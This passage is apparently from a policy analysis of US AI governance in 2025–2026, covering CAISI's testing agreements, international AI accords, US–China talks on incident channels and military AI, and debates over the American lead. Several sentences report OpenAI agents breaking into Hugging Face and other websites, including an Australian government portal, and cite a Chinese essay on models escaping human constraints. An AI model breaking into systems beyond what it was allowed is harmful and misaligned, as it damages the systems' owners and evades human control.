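CAISI's access to American models had grown by then. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which let testers see what a model could do if someone got past its defenses. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, although Lutnick had assigned CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations.

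The center's budget did not grow to match. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Garance Burke, Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reported that the center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The center had also lost staff and lacked a permanent director. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

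The center's name changed again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had begun calling AI "Super Intelligence" when he announced the September accord with AI companies, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

The White House was also taking more control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions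 on AI.

That could give the center more influence and perhaps more money, but it could also make the center's findings easier to suppress if they embarrassed the president or an AI company. Burke reported both arguments. Burke also reported that in August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, which supports the concern about suppression. The center continued some work with outside partners. In October, Scale AI partnered with it to publish DualChem, a test that should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

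### Narrowed and protected

The national security justification for its tests probably helped AISI survive early 2025, when Trump's officials could easily have closed a small office with "Safety" in its name. Biden had already used this justification when he gave AISI its main testing tasks in a national security memorandum, which made it easier for Trump's officials to keep them.

The race with China is a weaker explanation for what the center lost. Work on fairness and harms to individuals conflicted with the administration's campaign against "ideological bias", so Trump's officials would probably have dropped it even if China had no AI industry. Officials who thought testing was essential to winning the race would also have had good reason to spend more than $10 million a year on it. The race does explain the new work on Chinese models, which has produced useful information about their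 security but takes up a small staff's time.

System autonomy is the most troubling omission, given that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. CAISI's published agent security tests measure whether an outsider can hijack an agent, and the June order calls for tests of how well a model can hack. A model could resist hijacking and still break into a company's systems without anyone telling it to.

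## The United States and international AI agreements

By June 2025, Trump's officials had refused to sign an international statement on AI. That month, Lutnick told the renamed AI Safety Institute to oppose "burdensome" foreign rules, and officials soon rejected global AI rules altogether. In 2026, however, Trump agreed to regular talks with Beijing about AI's risks.

The race with China affects some kinds of agreement more than others. Broad declarations and United Nations processes include nearly every country, including China, but are usually not binding. Cooperation among allies excludes China, so officials can present it as a way to extend the American lead. Direct talks with China require the consent of the country the United States is competing against.

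### What Biden's officials agreed to

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose. They promised to identify shared risks, study them together and write national policies, which could differ. The declaration did not require any government to pass a law or test a model. The summit began a series of regular meetings and led to an international scientific report on AI safety chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

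On March 21, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The resolution encouraged governments to protect human rights when they use AI and to help poorer countries get access to it. Such resolutions are only recommendations. That July, the United States in turn supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure.

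The United States and China gave up little by supporting each other's resolutions. Neither resolution covered military AI or limited what companies could build, and Biden kept tightening chip controls on China during the same period.

The Biden administration made more detailed agreements with allies. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Under the code, companies would look for dangers before release, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members came from nine countries and the European Union, but not China. The members agreed to share technical knowledge and work toward common tests, and they tried out a joint test on one of Meta's Llama models. They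 did not promise to accept each other's results or to keep a dangerous model off the market.

The only treaty among these agreements came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries. Its convention on AI requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments use AI. It gives them more freedom in how they deal with private companies and exempts national security. The United States signed it in September 2024 but had not ratified it when Biden left office.

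Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that the United States and China should discuss AI, and officials from the two governments met in Geneva for a day in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The meeting produced no joint statement and no commitments.

The one result came on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office, when he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was already United States policy but was new for China, at least in public. That May, an American official had urged China and Russia to make the same promise, as the United States, Britain and France already had.

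The Lima statement provides no means of inspection, and neither country is known to have planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Still, it shows that seeing AI as a race does not rule out every agreement. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also saw AI as a contest with China, had recommended seeking a Chinese commitment to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands.

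A few weeks before Lima, the Biden administration had made American leadership on global norms half of its measure of success. Its record on norms was broad, but no agreement in force when Biden left office required an American company to do anything. Trump therefore had few obligations to escape, but he could change whether the United States kept taking part in meetings where firmer rules might develop.

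### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance described the new administration's position on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and be free of ideological bias, that the administration would resist excessive regulation, and that workers would benefit. He also warned governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, though he did not name China, whose vice premier was attending.

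Vance aimed much of his criticism at Europe, describing its rules on online content and personal data as burdens on American companies. The Action Plan later quoted his warning that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", a line that appears in the annotated text of CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). In the same passage, he said that such regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents, an argument about competition between companies that does not depend on China.

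About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories called for wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, less concentrated markets and attention to AI's energy use. The statement had no legal force, so signing it would not have imposed any rules on American developers.

The statement's language on inclusion and the environment, which Trump's officials were removing from government documents at home, is a more likely reason for the American refusal to sign the summit statement than the race with China. The statement was not binding, so it could not have slowed American companies. Britain, which had not made AI dominance its policy, also refused, because it found the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted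 more attention to the dangers of advanced AI, called the summit a missed opportunity. Vance's speech made clear that the United States did not refuse because the statement did too little about safety.

### Chinese influence and global governance

The Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, including the UN, the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It criticizes their work on AI for burdensome regulations, for vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas", and for Chinese companies' efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

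Only the complaint about Chinese companies matches the section's heading. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so Chinese influence can hardly be the main problem with what they produce. The heading seems to come from the dominance framing, but officials also objected to rules written by America's closest allies.

The section's recommendation is for the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in these bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Despite its complaints, the section does not call for the United States to leave any of the bodies. Michael Depp, a CNAS researcher, saw this as more a change of tone than of policy. Biden's officials had also wanted international standards to reflect American values and had competed with China to write them.

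Other analysts saw a larger change. Brookie, Herr and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published their reactions to the plan that week. Graham Brookie found more continuity with Biden than the rhetoric suggested, in areas such as infrastructure and chipmaking, but said the two administrations differed on "governance and guardrails". Trisha Ray noticed an apparent jibe at the G7's code of conduct. She thought the plan undermined efforts to reach consensus in the same bodies where it aimed to increase American influence.

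Trey Herr's practical objection was that the plan called for a renewed effort to counter China in standards organizations, but the State Department had closed the office responsible for that work earlier the same month. Standards take years of committee meetings, and a country that doesn't send experienced people will lose arguments to one that does. The closure is hard to reconcile with the idea that beating China in these organizations was driving the policy.

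The United States took an even harder line in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". No UN body had the power to control AI or was close to getting it, so he was mainly rejecting control that might develop later.

The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify that countries complied. He was therefore not against all international cooperation involving AI. The difference seems to be that his plan would limit weapons that governments had already banned, while AI governance might limit American companies.

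### China's rival proposals

China presented itself as the alternative to the United States. On July 26, 2025, three days after the U.S. Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China suggested basing the organization in that city. Li warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government also published its own action plan for global AI governance, which supported a central role for the UN, the sharing of open-source AI and help for developing countries.

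These proposals suit China's interests as well as its principles. Chinese companies that give away open-weight models gain from rules that encourage sharing, and China, which is cut off from advanced American chips, gains from a norm against such restrictions. An organization based in Shanghai might also be reluctant to criticize Chinese surveillance. But Li's offer had an advantage for governments in Africa or Southeast Asia that want a say in AI rules, because the American offer was mainly to sell them AI.

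The United States could lose influence over global AI standards, even while its companies lead in technology, if other governments write some of those standards in meetings that American officials avoid or refuse to take seriously. That possibility weakens the Action Plan's claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

### New Delhi and the UN scientific panel

Two events in February 2026 show how the United States separated statements it could live with from institutions it wanted to stop.

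Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He promoted American exports and told other countries that they could build their own AI industries on American technology. But the United States signed the summit's declaration, as did China. The Indian hosts had focused on access to AI and its economic benefits. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation, and its demands on signatories were no greater than those of the Paris statement. Signing it supports Depp's view, since a government opposed to all broad declarations would have refused this one too.

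In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The vote was 117 to 2, and Paraguay was the only other country opposed. The idea for the panel came from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted by consensus in September 2024, while Biden was president. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, also without a vote. Its 40 experts are to summarize research on AI's risks and benefits for governments, without recommending particular policies. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

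A general dislike of international bodies explains the American vote more simply than the AI race with China does. The group writes reports, which cannot themselves slow American developers, and its members include scientists from both countries, so it did not obviously favor China. The race explains the vote only if officials feared that the reports would lead to binding rules that American companies would obey and Chinese companies would not. That is possible, but it requires several assumptions. Trump had also begun to withdraw from the World Health Organization on his first day back in office, and in January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

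### What became of cooperation among allies

The United States stayed in the network of safety institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Common tests help companies sell in several countries without repeating the same work, so even officials who cared only about American exports would have had a reason to stay.

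New agreements with allies concentrated more on trade and supply. Technology deals with Britain and Japan in autumn 2025 included cooperation between CAISI and their AI institutes, and work on quantum computing and nuclear power. The United States suspended the British deal that December because of trade disputes. The same month, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, who had helped write the USCC's proposal for a race to AGI, led the effort as an under secretary of state. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined during the New Delhi summit.

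An alliance over minerals and chips fits the goal of dominance well because it can make each member less dependent on China while strengthening the American position. It doesn't settle how members should deal with a model that helps people build weapons. Washington also pressed allies to match its chip controls, which meant giving up sales to protect a lead held mainly by American companies.

Raul Brens, another Atlantic Council expert, thought the approach would cause trouble with countries that had invested in their own AI rules. He described the American offer as "buy American, trust American" and argued that trust depended on working out rules together. Mark Scott, in the same collection by Brookie and colleagues, was less pessimistic about Europe, finding that Washington and Brussels agreed on much domestic policy, including cutting red tape and training more workers. He expected conflict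 over how the United States promoted its interests abroad.

Their colleagues Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal pointed out that Britain and the European Union had also made winning an AI race their top priority, though each defined winning in its own way. The European Union still signed the Paris statement and passed a law regulating AI. A government can therefore want to win and still accept rules, so wanting to win does not by itself explain the American refusals.

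### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi first discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), they signed nothing and no chips shipped. They met again in Washington on September 24, ten days after Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

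This time the two governments published an agreement. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), published by China's state news agency, describes both in nearly the same words, alongside items on other subjects such as drug enforcement.

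The two governments' published accounts use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect, but it is a reason to compare both accounts before treating anything as a joint commitment.

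An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into several websites, including an Australian government portal. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese ministry's computers in the same way, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government and retaliate. With a channel, American officials could quickly tell them that it was an accident, name the company responsible and help stop the agent. This would make both countries safer without reducing the American lead.

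The published terms leave out most of what such a channel would need. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but so far it is less clearly defined than that hotline, for which the 1963 agreement specified the equipment and the cable routes.

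The race could also discourage officials from using the channel. A useful warning might reveal that an American company had lost control of a model, or show what the model could do. Officials in Washington and Beijing who think mainly about staying ahead would have a reason to say as little as possible. Unless the agreement specifies what they must report, both sides could stay silent without violating it.

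CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to finish a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces as soon as possible. That memorandum could matter more than the working groups in an emergency if military officers have to work out whether an AI system acted on orders.

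### Shenzhen, in writing and on television

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is the best-known result of the meeting, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it.

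China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not say that Trump agreed. The results of the two autumn meetings compare as follows.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
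|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | In writing | In writing |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | In writing | In writing |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Spoken, by Bessent | Not in Xinhua's report |
| AI in general under human control (November) | Bessent spoke only of military use | In writing, as Xi's own view |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Spoken, by Trump, without details | Not in Xinhua's report |

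Catherine Thorbecke reported Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and described an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but did not name any. It also reported that the presidents had discussed superintelligence, without defining the term.

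Bessent's own statements set out three different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who sent out a hundred drones and let them choose their own targets would follow the last rule, because a human launched the operation, but would break the first, because no human would review the drones' decisions. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only watching a screen.

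Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Compliance would be hard to verify even with a clear text. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can change the setting with a software update.

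The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form because Biden and Xi both put the Lima statement in writing. In February 2026, at a conference in Spain on military AI, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a declaration that included human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China declined. They may have preferred to settle the matter between themselves, or been willing to say something in private that they didn't want to sign.

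Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two statements are consistent if the understanding covers only matters that do not affect that lead. It would then exclude any limits on how fast companies develop AI or which models they may release.

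### "Robust" or "globalist" regulation

A few hours before he met Xi, Trump told the assembled leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool reports, also has "robust". But Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

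Opposition to "globalist" regulation would continue the position Kratsios took at the UN and leave Congress free to pass strict laws at home. Opposition to "robust" regulation would cover those laws too, and would be hard to reconcile with Trump's remark earlier that month that he didn't mind guardrails. "Robust" has somewhat better support because the pool reports and Bloomberg agree on it, though both may come from the same transcription. In either version, he also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

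Trump was speaking to foreign leaders and did not announce a new order or name a rule he wanted to remove, so the sentence changed nothing by itself. But on the same day he discussed guardrails with Xi, he warned governments that might have proposed common rules to expect American resistance.

Trump's officials were meanwhile willing to regulate AI across borders when the purpose was to hold China back. The new rule on remote access to chips took effect that same day, and Business Standard reported that it required licences for data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

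### Whether the race leaves room for agreement

In the talks of 2026, Trump agreed to an incident channel with China because some outcomes, such as an accidental war, would be terrible for both countries. That agreement refutes the strict form of a claim made by some critics of the dominance framing, that it rules out agreement with China because any deal Beijing accepts must help the rival. A race may even make such agreements more necessary. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline during an arms race, and allies with little fear of attack from each other need one less.

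The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the dominance framing allows agreements with China only if they leave American companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. Nothing Trump accepted in 2025 or 2026 would have made an American developer delay a model. But the same is true of what Biden agreed with Xi in Lima, before dominance became official policy, so the slogan cannot be the reason the deals with Beijing are narrow. Biden's officials also saw China as a competitor, and governments rarely let a rival restrict their most valuable industry.

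Trump differed more clearly from Biden on broad international processes. Biden's officials sponsored a UN resolution and supported the plan for a UN scientific panel on AI, while Trump's voted against appointing the panel's members. The race with China is a poor explanation for this, because Trump was willing to negotiate with China but not to let the panel write reports. He seems to object more to giving an international body any authority than to dealing with China. Direct talks also let a president take credit for a deal and drop it later without asking anyone.

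A proposal to slow down together, the kind of international coordination that Altman asked Washington to help with in September 2026, would be the real test of a policy that aims to keep the United States ahead. That aim does not automatically rule out a joint slowdown. Suppose American models are eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated in May, and the United States and China both agree to stop training larger models for six months. If both comply, the American lead is still eight months when training resumes. If China secretly continues at its old pace, the lead falls to two months. An official who wants to stay ahead could therefore accept a pause, but only if inspectors can verify it.

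When Trump treated a slower pace as a gift to China in September, he assumed that China would not slow down too. He may be right, but officials could investigate how China would behave and how well inspections would work. Governments might, for example, monitor the large data centers that training requires, although rented and smuggled chips would make that harder. Neither government's published list of results from September includes a limit on development or a study of how to verify a pause.

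American reluctance may not be the only obstacle to an agreement. China might object to a pause because it would preserve the American lead. Chinese officials have complained about American technology restrictions since Geneva, and they could demand access to better chips in return. Trump would then have to give up part of the lead to get an agreement on safety, a trade that no president had offered by December 2026.

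The two governments had not yet put their stated understanding on military AI in writing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish it and clarify which of Bessent's three versions they meant.

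## Whether a lead over China is a good measure of success

Whether an American president should give up part of the lead over China for a safety agreement depends on what the lead is for. People who measure success by that lead usually want it because they think it would prevent particular harms or give the country time to prevent them, and rarely because they think being ahead is good in itself.

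### What a lead could be good for

One argument for a lead over China is military. Officials believe AGI would greatly strengthen surveillance, weapons research and cyberattacks, and the first country to have it might find a way to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) breaks this reasoning into three steps. First, AI systems take over most of the research that improves AI, so the country with the best systems improves them fastest and its lead grows. Second, that country uses its systems to design new weapons and run the factories that make them. Third, it can destroy or threaten a rival's forces while suffering little harm itself. Strategists call this position a "decisive strategic advantage". If the reasoning is right, a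 lead of a few months could settle who holds power for decades, and little else about AI policy would matter as much.

Each step could fail. Spies could copy the leader's methods before its lead grew. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports both objections. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also doubts that an AI lead would give a country a decisive advantage, and *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says in its subtitle that neither country can achieve "true tech dominance". A weaker military argument holds even if these objections are correct. Better AI would help a country find software flaws or guide drones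 in an ordinary war, even if it could not win the war alone.

Another argument for an American lead is that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before states like China do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could watch and manipulate people so effectively that it would never fall. But a single American project with the same power could produce a dictator in the United States. An American lead could stop China from imposing its system on other countries, but it would do little for people who already live under it, because Chinese police could monitor them with a model six months behind the world's best.

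The argument about standards depends on customers, so it fits Sacks's view of the race as a contest for market share. The best model doesn't always win the most customers. The Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026) says leading Chinese models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. A government that wanted to set standards would therefore do better to measure market share than how many months ahead its country's models are.

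The best argument for measuring success by the lead is that a lead gives the United States time. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it to get safety right. American developers who were eight months ahead could stop for three months to fix a dangerous flaw and still be five months ahead. This argument doesn't depend on the United States gaining a decisive advantage or defeating anyone.

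The argument does require a government willing to use up its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Trump's would, because they think it has shown little concern for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Trump's posts in September 2026 support their doubt, although his openness to guardrails in November weakens it a little. The argument also fits badly with the criterion it is supposed to defend, because an official who judges success by the size of the lead would count the three-month stop as a loss even if it prevented a disaster.

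How much of its lead the United States could safely give up depends on what China would do in the meantime. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese developers create themselves from those they get from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers make a month of progress every month and get 40 percent of it from American sources. A five-month American pause would cut an eight-month lead to three months. If the United States first closed off those sources, Chinese developers would gain only three months during the pause, and the lead would still be five months. On this view, stopping distillation is valuable partly because the United States would then lose less of its lead during a slowdown.

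### What Chinese leaders have said they want

China's leaders want to lead in AI. In its 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of world leadership by 2030. In October 2018, Xi ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" (quoted in Abiri). These statements are evidence that Americans are not alone in seeing AI as a competition.

But a country can seek leadership in AI without racing to build AGI. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the "AI Plus" initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The initiative is meant to spread AI through Chinese industries, most urgently to strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, officials promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence",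 a term that, as Luong explained, does not necessarily mean AGI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries used at once without any one country winning a race.

A government could hide an AGI program, so its actions are better evidence than its stated plans. A serious state program would need a lot of computing power in one place, and Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to gather it. Such an effort would be hard to hide completely, although a smaller secret program might escape notice.

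Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training". He had the impression that Chinese companies were starting to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Chinese government could adopt the companies' goals later, so its policy documents from 2025 and early 2026 are a poor guide to what it will want in 2028.

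Chinese officials have also been inconsistent about the dangers of AI. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that China dismissed what it saw as American "fearmongering" after Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September 2026 (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). She thought Beijing was more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart. Yet that September China also published a new version of its AI safety framework that lists loss of control as a risk, according to 张's interview with the governance expert Nicolas Miailhe (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026).

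On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much stronger warning by Qing Yuan, who wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that AI might develop goals people did not expect, and even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion" in which it rapidly improves itself. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

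Qing Yuan did not call for slower development. The essay recommends giving industry room to experiment and starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also blames "certain countries" for splitting the global AI industry with repeated export controls, a familiar Chinese complaint. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, as jacquesthibs cautioned.

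The essay therefore doesn't show whether China is racing, because a government can fear losing control of AI and still try to build it first. It does give American officials reason to check one of their assumptions. Trump treated worry about AI destroying humanity as something that helped China, but an official journal of China's ruling party has now published the same worry.

### How large the American lead is

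Estimates of the American lead in models mostly fall between four and nine months. In June 2026, Sacks put it at six to nine months, as Moriarty reported. He was arguing against regulation, which looks more dangerous when the lead is short. CAISI's estimates that year were eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. CAISI is part of the American government, so an outside estimate is useful. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has some interest in open models looking good.

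Other estimates use scores instead of time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. This could be the same gap as eight months, though it sounds much smaller. If the best American model scored 97 on a test eight months ago and 100 today, a Chinese model that scores 97 now is both 3 percent and eight months behind.

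Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is also uncertain. Zhou reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth in July among 189 models compared by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and concluded that the gap was still narrowing. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) described Chinese advances that month as a crossroads for American policy. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. An official who judged policy by the lead could therefore have reached opposite conclusions in July and November.

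The American lead is much larger in computing power than in models, because Huawei can make so few AI chips. That advantage has put American models only a few months ahead, partly because of the diminishing returns that Lehane described, and partly because Chinese developers have rented chips abroad and distilled American models.

Adoption is hardest to compare. Zhou reports that 13 percent of companies in the European Union use AI, far fewer than in China or the United States, but does not say which of those two is ahead. American companies have more money to spend on AI, while developers around the world download Chinese open-weight models in huge numbers. The United States can therefore be far ahead in chips, slightly ahead in models and possibly behind in the use of open models, so a president who promises to keep "the lead" needs to specify which lead.

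### The argument that the race began as a fiction

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In a chapter that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues more fully that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI started as a fiction and largely remains one.

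He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and Chinese officials have not described AI as a contest for lasting world dominance. That description has come almost entirely from people in the West, many of whom stood to gain from it through investments, government contracts or lighter regulation. He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but that it is mostly between American companies.

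Transformer, in an article based on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, gives examples of how companies used the story:

- In 2017 Altman sought billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
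- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had military contracts, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war".

These examples show that companies profited from the story, often before anyone had good evidence for it. The USCC also lacked good evidence when it proposed a race to AGI in 2024. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces such talk largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security.

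But a company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Americans also did not invent the competition, since their fears grew after China published its 2017 plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is stronger against the claim that both governments are racing to AGI to gain permanent dominance than against the ordinary claim that they compete for economic and military advantage.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also assumes that public documents and spending reveal what Chinese leaders intend. Even if they do, China might become dangerous without racing. A country that only wanted better factories and hospitals could end up with models that are very good at hacking. He accepts that AI might one day let a leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. He disputes claims about what China is trying to do now more than claims about how much a lead could eventually matter.

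### The three risks of an AI race

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues consider what would happen if the United States raced China to superintelligence. They describe three dangers, and measuring the US lead captures some of them much better than others.

One danger of racing China is that the United States could lose. A country that starts a race because it is ahead may provoke a rival that had not been trying to compete. Measuring success by relative advantage shows this danger only after the rival has caught up.

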